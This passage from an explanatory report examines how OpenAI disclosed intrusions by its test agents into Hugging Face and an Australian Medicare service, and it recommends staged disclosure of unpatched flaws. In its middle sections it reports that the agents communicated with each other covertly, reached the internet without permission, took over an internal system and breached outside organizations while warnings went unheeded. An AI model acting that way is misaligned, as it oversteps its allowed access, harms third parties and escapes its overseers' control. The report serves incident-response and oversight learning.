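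The law gives these reports some protection. SB 53 exempts them from public records requests and requires the state to weigh trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety before passing the reports to other parts of government. The AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The company should still save the technical details of the flaw for a secure meeting, as Maya did when she reported the weak storage.

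None of these four rules expressly requires a developer to notify the victim when its model breaks into another organization. Other laws might, for example if the model exposed personal data. The post-mortem that SANS describes lists disclosure deadlines among its open questions. In 2026, OpenAI twice had to decide how to tell a victim, and it handled the two cases very differently.

### The Hugging Face and Medicare cases

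| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics service |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents got in | July 11 to 13 | June 18 (June 19 in Australia) |
| The victim noticed by itself | Yes, within days | Apparently not |
| OpenAI identified its agents' role | July 20 | By August 12 |
| OpenAI told the victim | July 20 | September 10 |
| Channel | Direct contact with Hugging Face | Email to a public inbox |
| First public account | Hugging Face, July 16 | Australia's prime minister, late September |

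Hugging Face published its first notice three days after the intrusion ended, while much about the attack was still unknown. The company said that an AI system had reached some internal datasets and credentials, that it didn't know which model was involved, and that it was still checking whether customer data was affected. It had reported the attack to law enforcement. It also advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

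The next day, OpenAI, which didn't yet suspect its own agents, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On July 19 an internal alert led OpenAI's responders to files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and on July 20 the responders found Hugging Face credentials among them. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response and had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies connected their investigations that day by exchanging a few specific clues. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

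Communication inside OpenAI had gone much worse in the preceding weeks. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, responders found that someone had taken over an internal system. They took it offline, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand that the agents were communicating with each other or why it mattered. Testing resumed on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. Several people had seen part of the problem, but nobody had put the parts together for someone with the authority to stop the tests.

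OpenAI has since changed its rules. It aims to have its monitoring system notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, unlike the advice that staff gave on June 27. OpenAI is also working out which behaviors staff must escalate and who decides when to notify affected outsiders. It claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody can test that claim on the original event, and an alert would have helped only if its recipients had acted differently from the staff in June.

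OpenAI's security team had documented the Australian Medicare incident internally by August 12, after a review covering billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days later. The email, about a "security vulnerability", arrived at 2:42 a.m. on September 10 at an address where the public can report security problems. Agency staff found it at 2:12 p.m. the next day, during what Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes as a daily sweep of the inbox. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the email nine days after OpenAI sent it.

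The message contained much of what the agency needed. It explained what the model had read, said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing. But staff who check a public inbox expect tips about possible flaws, and they could not tell from the address that a foreign company was reporting that its own system had intruded into a government service. A one-minute phone call to the agency's head of cybersecurity could have made this clear.

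The government was responsible for some of the delay. Services Australia took until September 15 to confirm the flaw, and more days passed before the news reached the prime minister's office. But that was roughly 38 days after OpenAI's internal record, and OpenAI sent nothing for the first 29. Its delay also mattered more than a delay in telling Hugging Face would have, because Hugging Face had already found the intruder and started repairs, while Services Australia apparently didn't know its service had a flaw that others could exploit.

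Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6. He said OpenAI had treated the incident as a technical matter and, in hindsight, should have contacted officials directly, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, which relays the Guardian. He also said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated, and Kwon said it would support a legal duty to report breaches. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) offers to help the government work out how developers should disclose such incidents. The company made these promises while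 trying to repair its reputation in a country where it wants to build data centers, and they will be easier to believe after it has reported another incident quickly.

An AI developer can prepare for an incident in which its system accesses another organization's without permission by keeping a list of emergency contacts at governments, cloud providers and companies that its models might plausibly reach. If it has no contact at the affected organization, it can call the national cybersecurity agency and ask to speak to the victim's security team. The caller should start with "our system accessed yours without permission," so the person who answers knows it isn't a routine tip. The caller should also give a phone number the agency can look up independently, because a criminal could tell the same story to trick staff into opening a file.

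### When to tell whom about an unpatched flaw

Telling people early lets them replace stolen passwords, search their own logs and disconnect a vulnerable system. It also spreads knowledge of the weakness before anyone has fixed it. These aims conflict much less if the company gives different people different facts at different times, which is called staged disclosure:

1. The victim and whoever can fix the flaw get the technical details at once, in private.
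2. Other people at risk learn how to protect themselves, without learning how the attack works.
3. The public learns what happened, what remains unknown and when to expect the next update.
4. Once a fix is available, the company or the vendor names the product and tells users which version to install.
5. Investigators publish a full account after users have had time to update.

OpenAI disclosed details of the Hugging Face intrusion in stages. It told the software company JFrog about a flaw in one of its products on July 6, and about other flaws after the intrusion. OpenAI's public statement of July 21 described what the product did but didn't name it (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI added the name on July 28. By then, according to Willison (2026), JFrog had published release notes for a new version that listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. OpenAI published its full technical report on August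 26.

Withholding the product's name for a week probably only partly protected JFrog's customers. Willison wrote that the product had "now been confirmed," which suggests that people had already been guessing, and the July 21 description would have let an expert narrow it down to a few candidates. A company that plans to describe a product publicly before a fix is ready should first ask the vendor how easily readers could identify it.

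The same approach would have suited the Medicare case. On August 12, OpenAI could have phoned Services Australia and said which service its model had entered, that the review was still going on, and that the agency might want to take the service offline. It could then have sent the details through a channel the agency chose. The call would not have helped another attacker unless he was already listening. The two sides could also have agreed on a date for a public statement. Information Age reported that messages later tabled in parliament show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

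Early statements will contain mistakes. On July 21 OpenAI wrote that one of the models involved was "pre-release." A week later, in a dated update above the original text, it explained that the model was a research prototype never meant for release. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that public reporting hasn't failed when claims change like this, but would fail if they were changed silently. Dated updates also let a regulator see what a company knew when it made each decision.

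Companies should be especially careful when they mention other organizations. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had been taking a test called ExploitGym, and a reader might have blamed its maintainers. According to Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said in a later timeline that the maintainers had no part in running OpenAI's test. It would be fairer to say so when first naming the organization, if the facts are known by then.

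Staged disclosure is hardest when there is no fix and many others are exposed. Suppose Nadia's team discovers on Monday, February 8, that the intruder got in through a flaw in a remote-access product that thousands of companies use. The vendor says a fix will take ten days. If Nadia's company warns nobody else, the intruder can use the flaw against the vendor's other customers until February 18. If it publishes the details, many more attackers could use it. The vendor could instead tell its customers on Monday to switch off the vulnerable feature, and explain why once the fix is out.

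Attackers may use that warning to find the flaw. But at least one capable attacker already knows about the flaw, so silence protects customers only from the others. If the vendor refuses to warn anyone, Nadia's company can set a date for publishing the workaround itself and take the problem to CISA, which coordinates such disclosures.
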